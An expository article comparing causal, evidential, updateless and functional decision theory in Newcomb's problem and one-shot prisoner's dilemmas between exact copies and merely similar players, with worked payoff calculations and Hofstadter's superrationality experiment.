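# Updateless and logical decision theory in one-shot dilemmas among similar reasoners

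## How causal, evidential, updateless and logical decision theories score a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. Rival theories mostly agree about everyday choices, but they disagree when several agents reason alike and each one's result depends on what all of them choose. Two copies of a computer program can be in this position, as can a million voters who think similarly. The situation is a one-shot dilemma if each agent chooses once, without communication, and no later round can reward or punish the choice.

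Under causal decision theory (CDT), a player treats the others' choices as fixed and chooses the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she treats her own choice as evidence about theirs. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might receive. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories in which she asks which output of her decision procedure would be best if every instance of the procedure produced it. The best-known published member of this family is functional decision theory (FDT).

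### Expected utility, dominance and equilibrium

All of these theories rank options by expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the chooser wants an outcome, and money can stand in for it here. To score an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a raffle ticket costs $3 and pays $10 with probability 0.4. Buying it scores 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 and refusing it scores 0, so someone who values money at face value buys the ticket. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* observes that almost nobody in the debate objects to ranking options this way. The dispute is over how to determine the probability of each outcome if she chooses a particular option.

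Some choices seem to need no probabilities. One act strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the others do, and weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Taking a free raffle ticket, for example, weakly dominates not taking it. The standard example of strict dominance is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation with discovering it in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a version in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 instead of 2, and if the other defects, it earns 1 instead of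 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates, although both players would prefer the 2 they get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they get from mutual defection.

Dominance reasoning goes wrong if the chooser can influence the circumstances she is comparing. For example, a student might prefer an evening at the cinema to an evening of studying whether she passes or fails, yet still have reason to study because studying raises her chance of passing. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) therefore restricts the principle to cases where the choice has no causal effect on the circumstances. Much of the dispute is about whether this restriction is strong enough, or whether the circumstances must also be equally probable given either act.

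A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, since under mutual cooperation either player can raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. Other games have several equilibria. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, it is an equilibrium for both to keep left and also for both to keep right. To test for an equilibrium, we suppose that one player deviates while the rest stay put, which may be impossible among players who reason identically.

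### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that divided decision theorists, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Nothing the chooser does now can change the contents.

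Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the arithmetic that favours taking one box. Given that the chooser takes only box B, it contains the million with probability 0.99, so she can expect $990,000. Given that she takes both boxes, box B contains the million with probability 0.01, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses these conditional probabilities, so it recommends taking only box B.

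A causal chooser, by contrast, uses the same probability *p* that box B is full when she evaluates either act, because her act has no influence on whether it is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce (2009) states the general rule in terms of "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the chooser cares about depend on what she does. She scores an act under each hypothesis and averages the scores, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses, that box B is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does, and taking both boxes scores $1,000 higher under each.

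The clash arises even when the predictor is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated that with these prizes, conditional expected utility favours taking one box once the predictor's estimated reliability exceeds 0.5005.

One-boxers point out that they end up rich. David Lewis, who took both boxes, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that no chooser can decide whether to get the million, because it is already either there or not. On this view, the predictor has decided to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reply that the predictor rewards the act it foresees, regardless of how the chooser arrives at it, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They judge a theory by how well its followers do. A critical review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects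 that measure. It argues that when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the money, the rational act is the one that guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who choose irrationally leave with a million. Both sides accept the same figures, so calculating the payoffs cannot settle the dispute. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

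### Two calculators and one sum

Logical decision theorists think that CDT misses a kind of dependence that is neither physical influence nor coincidence. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, illustrates it with an example adapted from Yudkowsky. Mayan engineers build a multiplying device from cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song Dynasty China, who have no contact with them, automate the abacus. Both groups enter 758,439 and 990,452. Nobody has worked out the product, so for either machine the chance that the third digit is even seems to be one half. If someone then reads an odd third digit off the Chinese machine, the Mayan digit must be odd too, provided both machines work.

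A diagram of physical causes gives the wrong answer because no arrow links the machines, so the probability for the Mayan digit stays at one half. Adding the machines' construction and any history they share doesn't help, because once an observer knows that both machines work, the two outputs are again independent in the diagram. Altair, following Yudkowsky, adds a node for the product itself, a mathematical fact that nobody yet knows, with arrows to both outputs. A reading from one machine then gives information about the product, and through the product about the other machine.

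In what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, two results come from the same procedure, so if one were different, the other would be too. Two calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both display 7336, and if the sum were different, both displays would change. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because one could have been green while the other was still pink. FDT treats a decision procedure as a calculation that can run in several places, including inside a predictor's model of the chooser.

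### The four rules side by side

The rules for CDT and FDT use an operation from Judea Pearl's theory of causal models, written *do*. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Ordinary conditioning instead revises every belief for which the new fact is evidence. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* illustrates the difference with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, given that Kennedy died of gunshot wounds. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim. EDT supposes an act in the first way, as if learning that it had happened, while CDT supposes it in the second way, as a change to what happened.

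In the table, *o* is an outcome, U(*o*) is its utility, *x* is what the chooser has observed, and Σ means to sum over all outcomes.

| Theory | What receives the score | Score | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | an act *a* | Σ P(*o* given *x* and *do*(act = *a*)) × U(*o*) | both boxes |
| EDT | an act *a* | Σ P(*o* given *x* and act = *a*) × U(*o*) | one box |
| FDT | an output *a* of the decision procedure for input *x* | Σ P(*o* given *do*(output for *x* = *a*)) × U(*o*) | one box |
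| UDT | a whole policy *f* | Σ P(*o* given policy = *f*) × U(*o*), with probabilities from before any observation | one box |

In Newcomb's problem, FDT gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but calculates them differently. It sets the output of the decision procedure to "one box" or "two boxes", and this changes both the chooser's act and the forecast, because the predictor has in effect run the same procedure.

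McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes UDT as an algorithm that chooses its policy before any input arrives. It computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. When an input comes, it looks up the output that mapping assigns, without revising the expected utilities. UDT therefore differs from CDT and EDT when box B is transparent too and the predictor fills it only if it predicts that the chooser, on seeing the million, will leave the $1,000. Someone who follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes on seeing that B is full, while someone who follows UDT leaves the $1,000. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the average winnings at $990,010 for UDT and $11,000 for CDT and EDT.

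MacDermott and colleagues separate the question of whether choosers should revise their probabilities on what they have seen from the dispute over causes and evidence, which concerns the correlations to preserve when considering a different choice. They count FDT as updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, though the formula in their paper ranks single outputs. When the players observe nothing before choosing, updating makes no difference, and FDT and UDT can use the same calculation. An updateless chooser who counts only physical causation still defects against her twin, so updatelessness alone does not make copies cooperate.

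The rules also differ in what a chooser must know to apply them. For EDT, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, she could watch similar agents in the same predicament and record how each act turned out. (She gets no score for an act she is certain she will not perform, since conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined.) For CDT, she would need something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts. For FDT, she needs to know what depends on the output of her decision procedure, and nobody has shown how to learn this by observation or experiment. The output of a fixed procedure for a fixed input is also a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output means imagining a contradiction, much like imagining a different sum for 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares concede both points and call the discovery of such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem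 for their theory. The dependencies are easy to identify for two identical programs, but harder for reasoners who are only roughly alike, because it is unclear what counts as the same procedure.

These theories developed over about half a century. Nozick's 1969 article set dominance against conditional expected utility. In 1979 Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite side from Lewis in his 1983 columns for Scientific American, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). His principle of superrationality is that players in the same position who reason equally well should assume they will all reach the same answer. UDT began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong that Dai wrote partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky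 had talked of a "timeless" decision theory without publishing it. Yudkowsky posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, within a week and a full paper followed in 2010. Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately. UDT changed to choosing whole policies in February 2010, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published FDT in October 2017.

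### Where correlation comes from

Two choices are correlated if learning one changes the probability of the other, whether or not either causes the other. The correlation can arise from a common cause, one party's prediction of the other, or a procedure both parties run, and the theories treat these cases differently.

Arbital's example of a common cause is toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that, in the story, makes people fonder of cats. The chooser is deciding whether to pet a cat that is certified healthy, so petting it cannot infect her. Suppose that 20% of people who pet the cat turn out to carry the parasite, compared with 10% of those who don't, and that being free of infection is worth $100 and petting the cat is worth $1. EDT scores petting at $80 + $1 = $81 and not petting at $90, so it recommends not petting. CDT assigns the same chance of infection to both choices, so petting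 comes out $1 ahead. FDT agrees with CDT here because the infection does not depend on any computation of her decision. Dai's UDT has no full formal definition, but MacDermott and colleagues read it as intended to follow the same kind of dependence as FDT.

Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that a person who notices how fond she feels of the cat already has the bad news, so petting it tells her nothing more. This restores the sensible verdict, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following a version of EDT that relies on the defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

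One party predicts another by using a model of it, which can be crude. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. An agent using causal decision theory treats the prediction as fixed when it compares its options, whereas under EDT and FDT the prediction varies with the agent's choice, to the extent that the prediction is reliable.

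Two players' choices can be linked because they run the same procedure, even if neither models the other. In a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, the plainest case, CDT holds the copy's choice fixed, while the other three theories let it change with the chooser's own. Such players usually have a common cause in their past, such as the copying itself or, in Altair's examples, learning decision theory at the same sort of college or hearing the same briefing before the game. FDT does not require a shared origin, however. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine species that arrive independently at the same theory of choice, as they might at the same arithmetic, and those species' choices would still depend on one procedure.

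Similar people's choices tend to be correlated for more than one reason. Two voters who read the same newspaper may vote alike because they weigh its arguments in the same way, or because its sports pages put them both in a bad mood. A voter who follows evidential decision theory counts the whole correlation, unless she has already noticed her mood, because her vote then gives her no further evidence of the other voter's mood. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she counts only the part that comes from their shared reasoning.

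## The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

Suppose an engineer copies a deterministic program, one whose code and inputs fully determine its behavior. She runs the two copies in separate rooms and gives them identical inputs, including a description of the game. Each copy must either cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other player is its copy, cannot contact it, and aims only to maximize its own payoff. The table shows the payoff to the copy that chooses the row.

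| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 |

Each number is one lower than in Soares and Fallenstein's version of the dilemma, so the differences between outcomes are the same.

The dilemma depends on the copies being selfish. If each valued the other's payoff as much as its own, it would value mutual cooperation at 2, one copy cooperating while the other defects at 1, and mutual defection at 0. Each copy would then gain 1 by cooperating, whatever the other did, so even a causal decision theorist would recommend cooperating.

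### What each theory advises

A copy that follows CDT assigns some probability *p* to the other copy cooperating, and uses the same *p* to evaluate both acts. Cooperating has an expected payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1. Defecting has an expected payoff of *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, which is the dominance argument in numbers. Both copies make this calculation and defect, so each gets 0.

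The result is the same if a copy cannot tell which of the two it is. Some writers have hoped that such uncertainty would lead a causal chooser to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because if she might be a simulation inside the predictor's computer, her act might cause the predictor to fill the box. A selfish copy in the prisoner's dilemma has no such reason to cooperate, because whichever copy it is, its act has no effect on the other's, and defecting raises its payoff by 1.

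Under EDT, the copy weights each payoff by the probability of the other's act given its own. If it cooperates, the other copy cooperates with probability 1, so cooperating scores 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1. If it defects, the other copy defects with probability 1, so defecting scores 0 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 0. The payoffs of 2 and −1 don't affect the scores because mismatched choices have probability zero. The copy cooperates because cooperating scores higher.

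Under FDT, the copy asks what would follow if the program produced "cooperate" on these inputs. The program runs in both rooms, so both copies would cooperate and each would get 1. If it produced "defect", each would get 0. Yudkowsky and Soares have the chooser ask how her train of thought should conclude, given that her twin is following the same reasoning.

A copy that follows UDT compares policies by their value before it receives an observation. Both copies are certain to receive the same observation, so it only needs to compare cooperating in response with defecting. Cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0, so the copy cooperates.

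Hofstadter's superrationality also gives this answer. However, Technically Exists' *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* points out that superrationality does not extend to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor and the chooser face different decisions.

### Why EDT and FDT agree

EDT and FDT give cooperation the same score for different reasons. An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation would be evidence that the other copy cooperates too, while an FDT agent cooperates because the same computation produces both copies' choices. This difference affects what the theories recommend once a copy has a firm forecast of its own choice.

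Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to choose badly and would choose well only if cosmic rays hit its hardware, so that choosing well is evidence of damage. One of the copies could be in the same position if we relax the assumption that nothing can disturb the machines. Suppose this copy is almost certain that it will defect, and believes that only a cosmic ray striking its own circuits could make it cooperate. The ray would miss the machine in the other room, so if this copy cooperates, the other almost certainly defects. EDT therefore scores cooperating at about −1 and defecting at about 0, and the copy defects, as it predicted. A functional chooser with the same forecast would still compare the program's two possible outputs, score cooperation at 1 and defection at 0, and cooperate.

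EDT's advice to cooperate therefore depends on the copy being unsure of its own choice for the right sort of reason. If the program is deterministic, a sufficiently accurate description of it gives every act but one a probability of zero, leaving EDT only one act to score. Soares and Fallenstein note that a designer could add artificial uncertainty about the act, but they find this unsatisfactory.

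### Writing on the other copy's whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to argue for cooperating. Each copy is in a room with a whiteboard, and the rooms are so far apart that light could not travel between them before both copies have chosen. If one copy writes a sentence on its board, the same sentence appears on the other board. If someone offers it ten million dollars to make the boards differ, it will fail, because the other copy will think of all the same tricks. Carlsmith concludes that each copy in effect controls what the other does, and that defecting against such a partner is crazy.

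Leslie (1991) earlier made a similar claim about a person with an exact double in the other half of the universe. The person can kill a bird there just by throwing a stone at one here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it just as good as real causation for guaranteeing that something gets done.

This kind of control has limits that ordinary control does not. If a technician wiped the board in one room, the writing in the other would remain. A coin tossed in only one room could also make the boards differ, because the copies would no longer have identical inputs. The boards match only to the extent that the shared program determines what is written on them. A causal theorist who uses the *do* operation to set one copy's act treats the choice as a change made from outside the program, like the technician's interference. A functional theorist applies the operation to the program's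 output, which changes both boards.

The control is also mutual. It is more accurate to say that the program controls both boards than that one copy controls the other, because neither copy can make the other do anything it would not have done anyway.

This kind of control also extends to the past. Suppose the engineer makes the copy on Monday and the two copies choose on Friday. By Monday, the code and the planned inputs already determine Friday's choice. If a copy controls its partner's act on Friday, it seems equally to control what Monday's code was going to produce. Carlsmith accepts that the copy's choice on Friday settles what was already true of Monday's code, though it changes nothing about Monday. The argument relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier events determined it. In a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the past, and Carlsmith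 sees no reason why a chooser who can decide the future could not also decide such facts about the past. A causal theorist can accept compatibilism and still treat the past and future differently, because the act has effects only in the future.

Determinism creates a problem for the popular argument that the copies should cooperate because only matched outcomes are possible. If the program defects, mutual cooperation is as impossible as a mismatch. Both matched outcomes seem possible to the copy only because it has not finished working out its choice. Logical impossibility therefore can't explain why the copy should compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and ignore the mismatches. An evidential theorist can explain this by what the copy knows, and a functional theorist by a rule for imagining that the program had a different output.

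### The causal theorist's defence

Causal decision theorists know that the copies will make the same choice. Lewis used the dominance argument to conclude that defecting is rational, no matter how alike the two prisoners are or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a psychological twin as auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so. The distinction comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 separated two kinds of expected utility. One, which they called value, uses conditional probabilities to measure how welcome the news of an act would be. The other, called utility, measures how well the act would serve the chooser's ends, using the probabilities of statements such as "if I were to cooperate,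 the other copy would cooperate". Because the rooms are isolated, Gibbard and Harper would give this statement the same probability as the claim that the other copy cooperates.

Some critics reply that when the copies are certain to choose alike, the choice is between getting 1 by cooperating and getting 0 by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Howard Sobel, rejects the same argument in Newcomb's problem. By its reasoning, a copy who cooperates is certain to get 1 but would still have done better by defecting.

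This answer depends on how we read "would have". In making such comparisons, Lewis excludes backtracking counterfactuals, in which we suppose that the present is different and infer that the past must have been different too. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that ordinary English often allows backtracking. If someone is obsessive about sleeping for eight hours, we naturally say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. The paper grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate that they mean non-backtracking conditionals. This makes their theory clear, but they still need to show that such conditionals should guide a rational chooser.

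Carlsmith objects that CDT evaluates options using payoffs the chooser should not expect. If a copy is 99% sure that the other will defect, CDT scores cooperating at 2 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.98, although a copy that cooperates is certain to receive 1. A causal theorist can answer that the score measures how well cooperating would turn out in the circumstances the copy believes it is in, where its partner is very probably defecting, and was never meant to forecast the payoff.

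CDT's advice also depends on when someone asks for it. If a programmer who follows CDT is writing a program that will later be copied, she makes it cooperate, because her decision causes what both copies do. If she can edit only one copy after the copying, she makes that one defect. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory of rational choice should not advise its followers to stop using it before such a dilemma arises. They report that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that, in Newcomb's problem, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational.

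### "Why aren't you rich?"

Pairs of copies that cooperate get 1 each, and pairs that defect get nothing. Defectors therefore face the same objection as two-boxers in Newcomb's problem: if they are so rational, why aren't they rich? José Luis Bermúdez has challenged Lewis's view that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends it.

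Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people. No predictor rewards the copies, so two-boxers have to restate the answer in terms of the options each copy has. A cooperating copy has a cooperating partner, so it can get 1 by cooperating or 2 by defecting. A defecting copy has a defecting partner, so it can get only −1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. On the causal view, the defector chooses the better of its two options and the cooperator chooses the worse, even though the cooperator ends up with more.

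The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the argument from riches to advising people to fly First Class because First Class passengers are rich. The comparison shows that the wealth of people who do something is not always a good reason to do it. But a traveller can check her bank balance before booking, and then she learns nothing new about her wealth from her choice of ticket. A copy that is still deliberating has no such independent evidence of what its partner will do.

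Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe recalls an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Fred saw a million dollars in one box and left the $1,000 in the other, while Erica saw that her million-dollar box was empty. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, but he still left richer than she did. Erica replies, in line with Arif Ahmed, that wealth is a fair test only between people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred had different evidence from her, but she and Chloe faced the same choice when the box was opaque.

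Chloe still thinks the comparison is unfair, because one-boxers find more money in front of them. She proposes comparing each chooser's payoff with what that chooser would have got by acting differently in the same circumstances. In the copies' payoff table, Erica compares the two cells where the copies act alike and finds that cooperators get 1 and defectors get 0. Chloe instead compares the cells within each column, where the other copy's choice is fixed. Cooperators would have got 2 instead of 1 by defecting, and defectors would have got −1 instead of 0 by cooperating, so by her test only the cooperators choose irrationally.

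Chloe's test has a problem in another of Gallow's games, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the player not to choose. Players who choose the black door average $20 and would have averaged $80 by choosing the white one. The reverse is true for players who choose the white door, so both choices fail the test. Defecting against a copy passes it, but a general account of rationality needs something better. Chloe revises hers, eventually linking rationality to the wealth a chooser creates over the long run instead of the wealth the chooser ends up with.

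The argument from riches can also count against EDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a wealthy trading program that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. She demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. An evidential program pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal. Its average loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A program that refuses loses an average of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

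An evidential theorist can answer by applying Ahmed's restriction and comparing only programs that have received the demand. Among these, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. Functional theorists make the comparison from before the demand arrives. In the dilemma between copies, nothing the players receive before choosing distinguishes cooperators from defectors, so cooperators do better on either comparison.

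Lewis thought the argument from riches ended in a standoff. He imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for anyone who makes the choice EDT condemns. The announcement would make that choice excellent news, so EDT would recommend it, which is a contradiction. Evidential theorists therefore cannot accept that a predictor might openly and reliably reward what they consider irrational, whereas causal theorists can. Each side can consistently keep its view of what the riches prove. *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument does not resolve the debate.

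### What each side has to deny

Causal theorists and those who recommend cooperating agree that neither copy's act causes the other's, and that the copies will still act alike. Causal theorists conclude that a copy should defect because they also hold that a chooser should treat as fixed whatever her act does not cause. Anyone who recommends cooperating must deny this additional premise.

Evidential and functional theorists can reject the argument for defecting in different ways. An evidential theorist may concede that a cooperator would have got 2 by defecting, in Lewis's sense of "would", but reply that this is the wrong basis for choosing. A functional theorist denies that the cooperator would have got 2, because if the program had produced "defect", the other copy would have defected as well. This reply requires an account of what would follow if a fixed computation had a different result.

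The causal theorist accepts that copies that cooperate get 1 and copies that defect get 0, but she must deny that this is a reason for a copy to cooperate. She must also accept that two copies can each choose rationally, know in advance that they will make the same choice, and both get 0.

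## The prisoner's dilemma between players who are merely alike

Exact copies always choose alike, so a copy that cooperates can count on its partner to cooperate. People who think in similar ways sometimes choose differently, so someone who cooperates because she expects the others to may be the only one who does. Whether she should take that risk depends on the payoffs and on how much she can infer about the others' choices from her own.

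### Hofstadter's twenty letters

In 1983 Hofstadter tried out superrationality on twenty of his friends. He sent each of them a letter proposing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with prize money from Scientific American. Each friend had to telephone a single answer, "C" or "D", which would serve as their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would earn $57 (19 × $3) if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. The letter told the friends to win as much money as they could for themselves and to consult nobody, and it said they were all about equally bright.

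Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each defector collected $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator collected $3 from each of the other five cooperators, for a total of $15.

Several defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep because he wanted to cooperate, but he reasoned that his choice could not affect the others' answers, so he might as well treat them as fixed. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperative strategies do in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The cooperators' reasons had little to do with superrationality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating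 than $10 earned by defecting, Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

Hofstadter had hoped for twenty Cs. He compared the dilemma to long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire who divides 507 by 13 can be sure that a boy in California who does the sum correctly will get the same answer, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone determines what to do in the dilemma, all twenty players must reach the same answer, so they need only compare $57 with $19. Hofstadter applied this even to a player who has the others' answers in sealed envelopes on her desk. A pupil who finds a mistake in her division changes her mind about what the other pupils wrote, without changing what is in their envelopes.

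Scott Buresh came close to this way of thinking. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much, and defected. Hofstadter objects that Buresh assumed the other players wavered as he did, but not that they would also make the calculation that led him to defect.

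By Hofstadter's account, nearly all of his friends missed the argument, so the trial does not show that superrational players would defect. Suppose that a superrational player had taken part, that some of the other nineteen were certain to choose as she did, and that the rest cooperated 30% of the time, as the whole group did. If eight were certain to match her, she could expect $33.90 from cooperating and $32.20 from defecting. With seven or fewer, defecting would have paid more. The friends' stated reasons suggest that far fewer than eight would have matched her, so she should have defected even if she accepted everything Hofstadter said about ideal reasoners.

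### How much correlation cooperation needs

The calculation is simpler with two players and the payoffs used for the copies, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Suppose a player thinks the other will match her choice with probability *m*, whichever act she chooses. Under EDT, cooperating scores *m* × 1 + (1 − *m*) × (−1) = 2*m* − 1, and defecting scores *m* × 0 + (1 − *m*) × 2 = 2 − 2*m*. Cooperating scores higher if *m* is above 0.75. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71.

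The chance of a match may differ between the two acts. Let *c* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that she does, and *d* the probability given that she defects. Her expected payoff is 2*c* − 1 if she cooperates and 2*d* if she defects, so she should cooperate if *c* − *d* is greater than one half. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation raises it by 2. The threshold of one half is the ratio of that loss to that gain.

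Frequent agreement is not enough to give an evidential player a reason to cooperate. Two strangers who each cooperate 95% of the time, regardless of what the other is like, make the same choice about 90% of the time. But *c* and *d* are both 0.95, so an evidential player who knows this defects. Her decision depends on how much her own choice should change her expectation of the other player's, and that change can be zero even when the two players nearly always agree.

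More players can lower the threshold. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts Hofstadter's game so that each of twenty participants either takes $5 or gives $2 to each of the other nineteen. Cooperating costs a player $5, but she can receive up to 19 × $2 = $38 from the others. An evidential player therefore cooperates if doing so raises each other player's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

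Larger stakes for the same cost have a similar effect. The statistician Radford Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each authorised a payment of $1 million to the other, because company rules forbid payments to oneself. The rules then change, and each may replace her payment with one of $1,000 to herself. Neither can contact the other, both will leave for countries without extradition treaties, and neither cares what happens to the other. Replacing the payment is defecting, and it gains $1,000 whatever the other does. The other's cooperation is worth $1 million, so an evidential player cooperates if *c* − *d* is greater than 0.001.

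*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives an example that casts some doubt on this rule. Sue cooperates with probability 0.2 if Alice cooperates and 0.1 if Alice defects. Under EDT, Alice should give up a certain $1,000 to double her chance of a million, even though she will probably get nothing in return. Neal wonders whether people who accept EDT would follow it in a Newcomb problem with these probabilities, though he suspects that they would be more willing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

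### One choice as evidence about another

Neal explains how Alice's choice can be evidence about Sue's even though the two have never discussed the dilemma. Both belong to some population of embezzlers, a fraction *q* of whom would cooperate. Alice does not know *q*, but if she regards herself as typical, her own choice is a sample of one from the population and should move her estimate of *q* a little. That estimate is also her probability that Sue cooperates.

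To calculate the size of the move, Neal represents Alice's initial opinion about *q* by a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution. This is a bell-shaped or U-shaped curve over the possible rates from 0 to 1, flat when *a* = 1 and always symmetric about one half. It corresponds roughly to the knowledge of someone who has watched 2*a* people face the dilemma and seen half of them cooperate. If Alice now cooperates, the count becomes *a* + 1 cooperators out of 2*a* + 1, and her estimate rises to

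(*a* + 1) / (2*a* + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(4*a* + 2).

If she defects, it falls by the same amount, to 1/2 − 1/(4*a* + 2), so the two estimates differ by *c* − *d* = 1/(2*a* + 1).

| *a* | Estimate if she cooperates | Estimate if she defects | EDT's advice, standard payoffs | EDT's advice, Neal's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.167 | cooperate | cooperate |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | defect | cooperate |
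| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 | defect | cooperate |
| 1,000 | 0.50025 | 0.49975 | defect | defect |

With Neal's stakes, Alice should cooperate as long as *a* is below about 500, meaning that her knowledge of people like herself amounts to fewer than about a thousand earlier cases. With the standard payoffs, *a* must be below one half, so even someone who thinks every cooperation rate equally likely (*a* = 1) should defect. Alice should cooperate with these payoffs only if she already suspects that nearly everyone in the population makes the same choice, without knowing which one. Hofstadter's claim that the answers will be all Cs or all Ds is the extreme case, in which *a* approaches 0 and *c* − *d* approaches 1.

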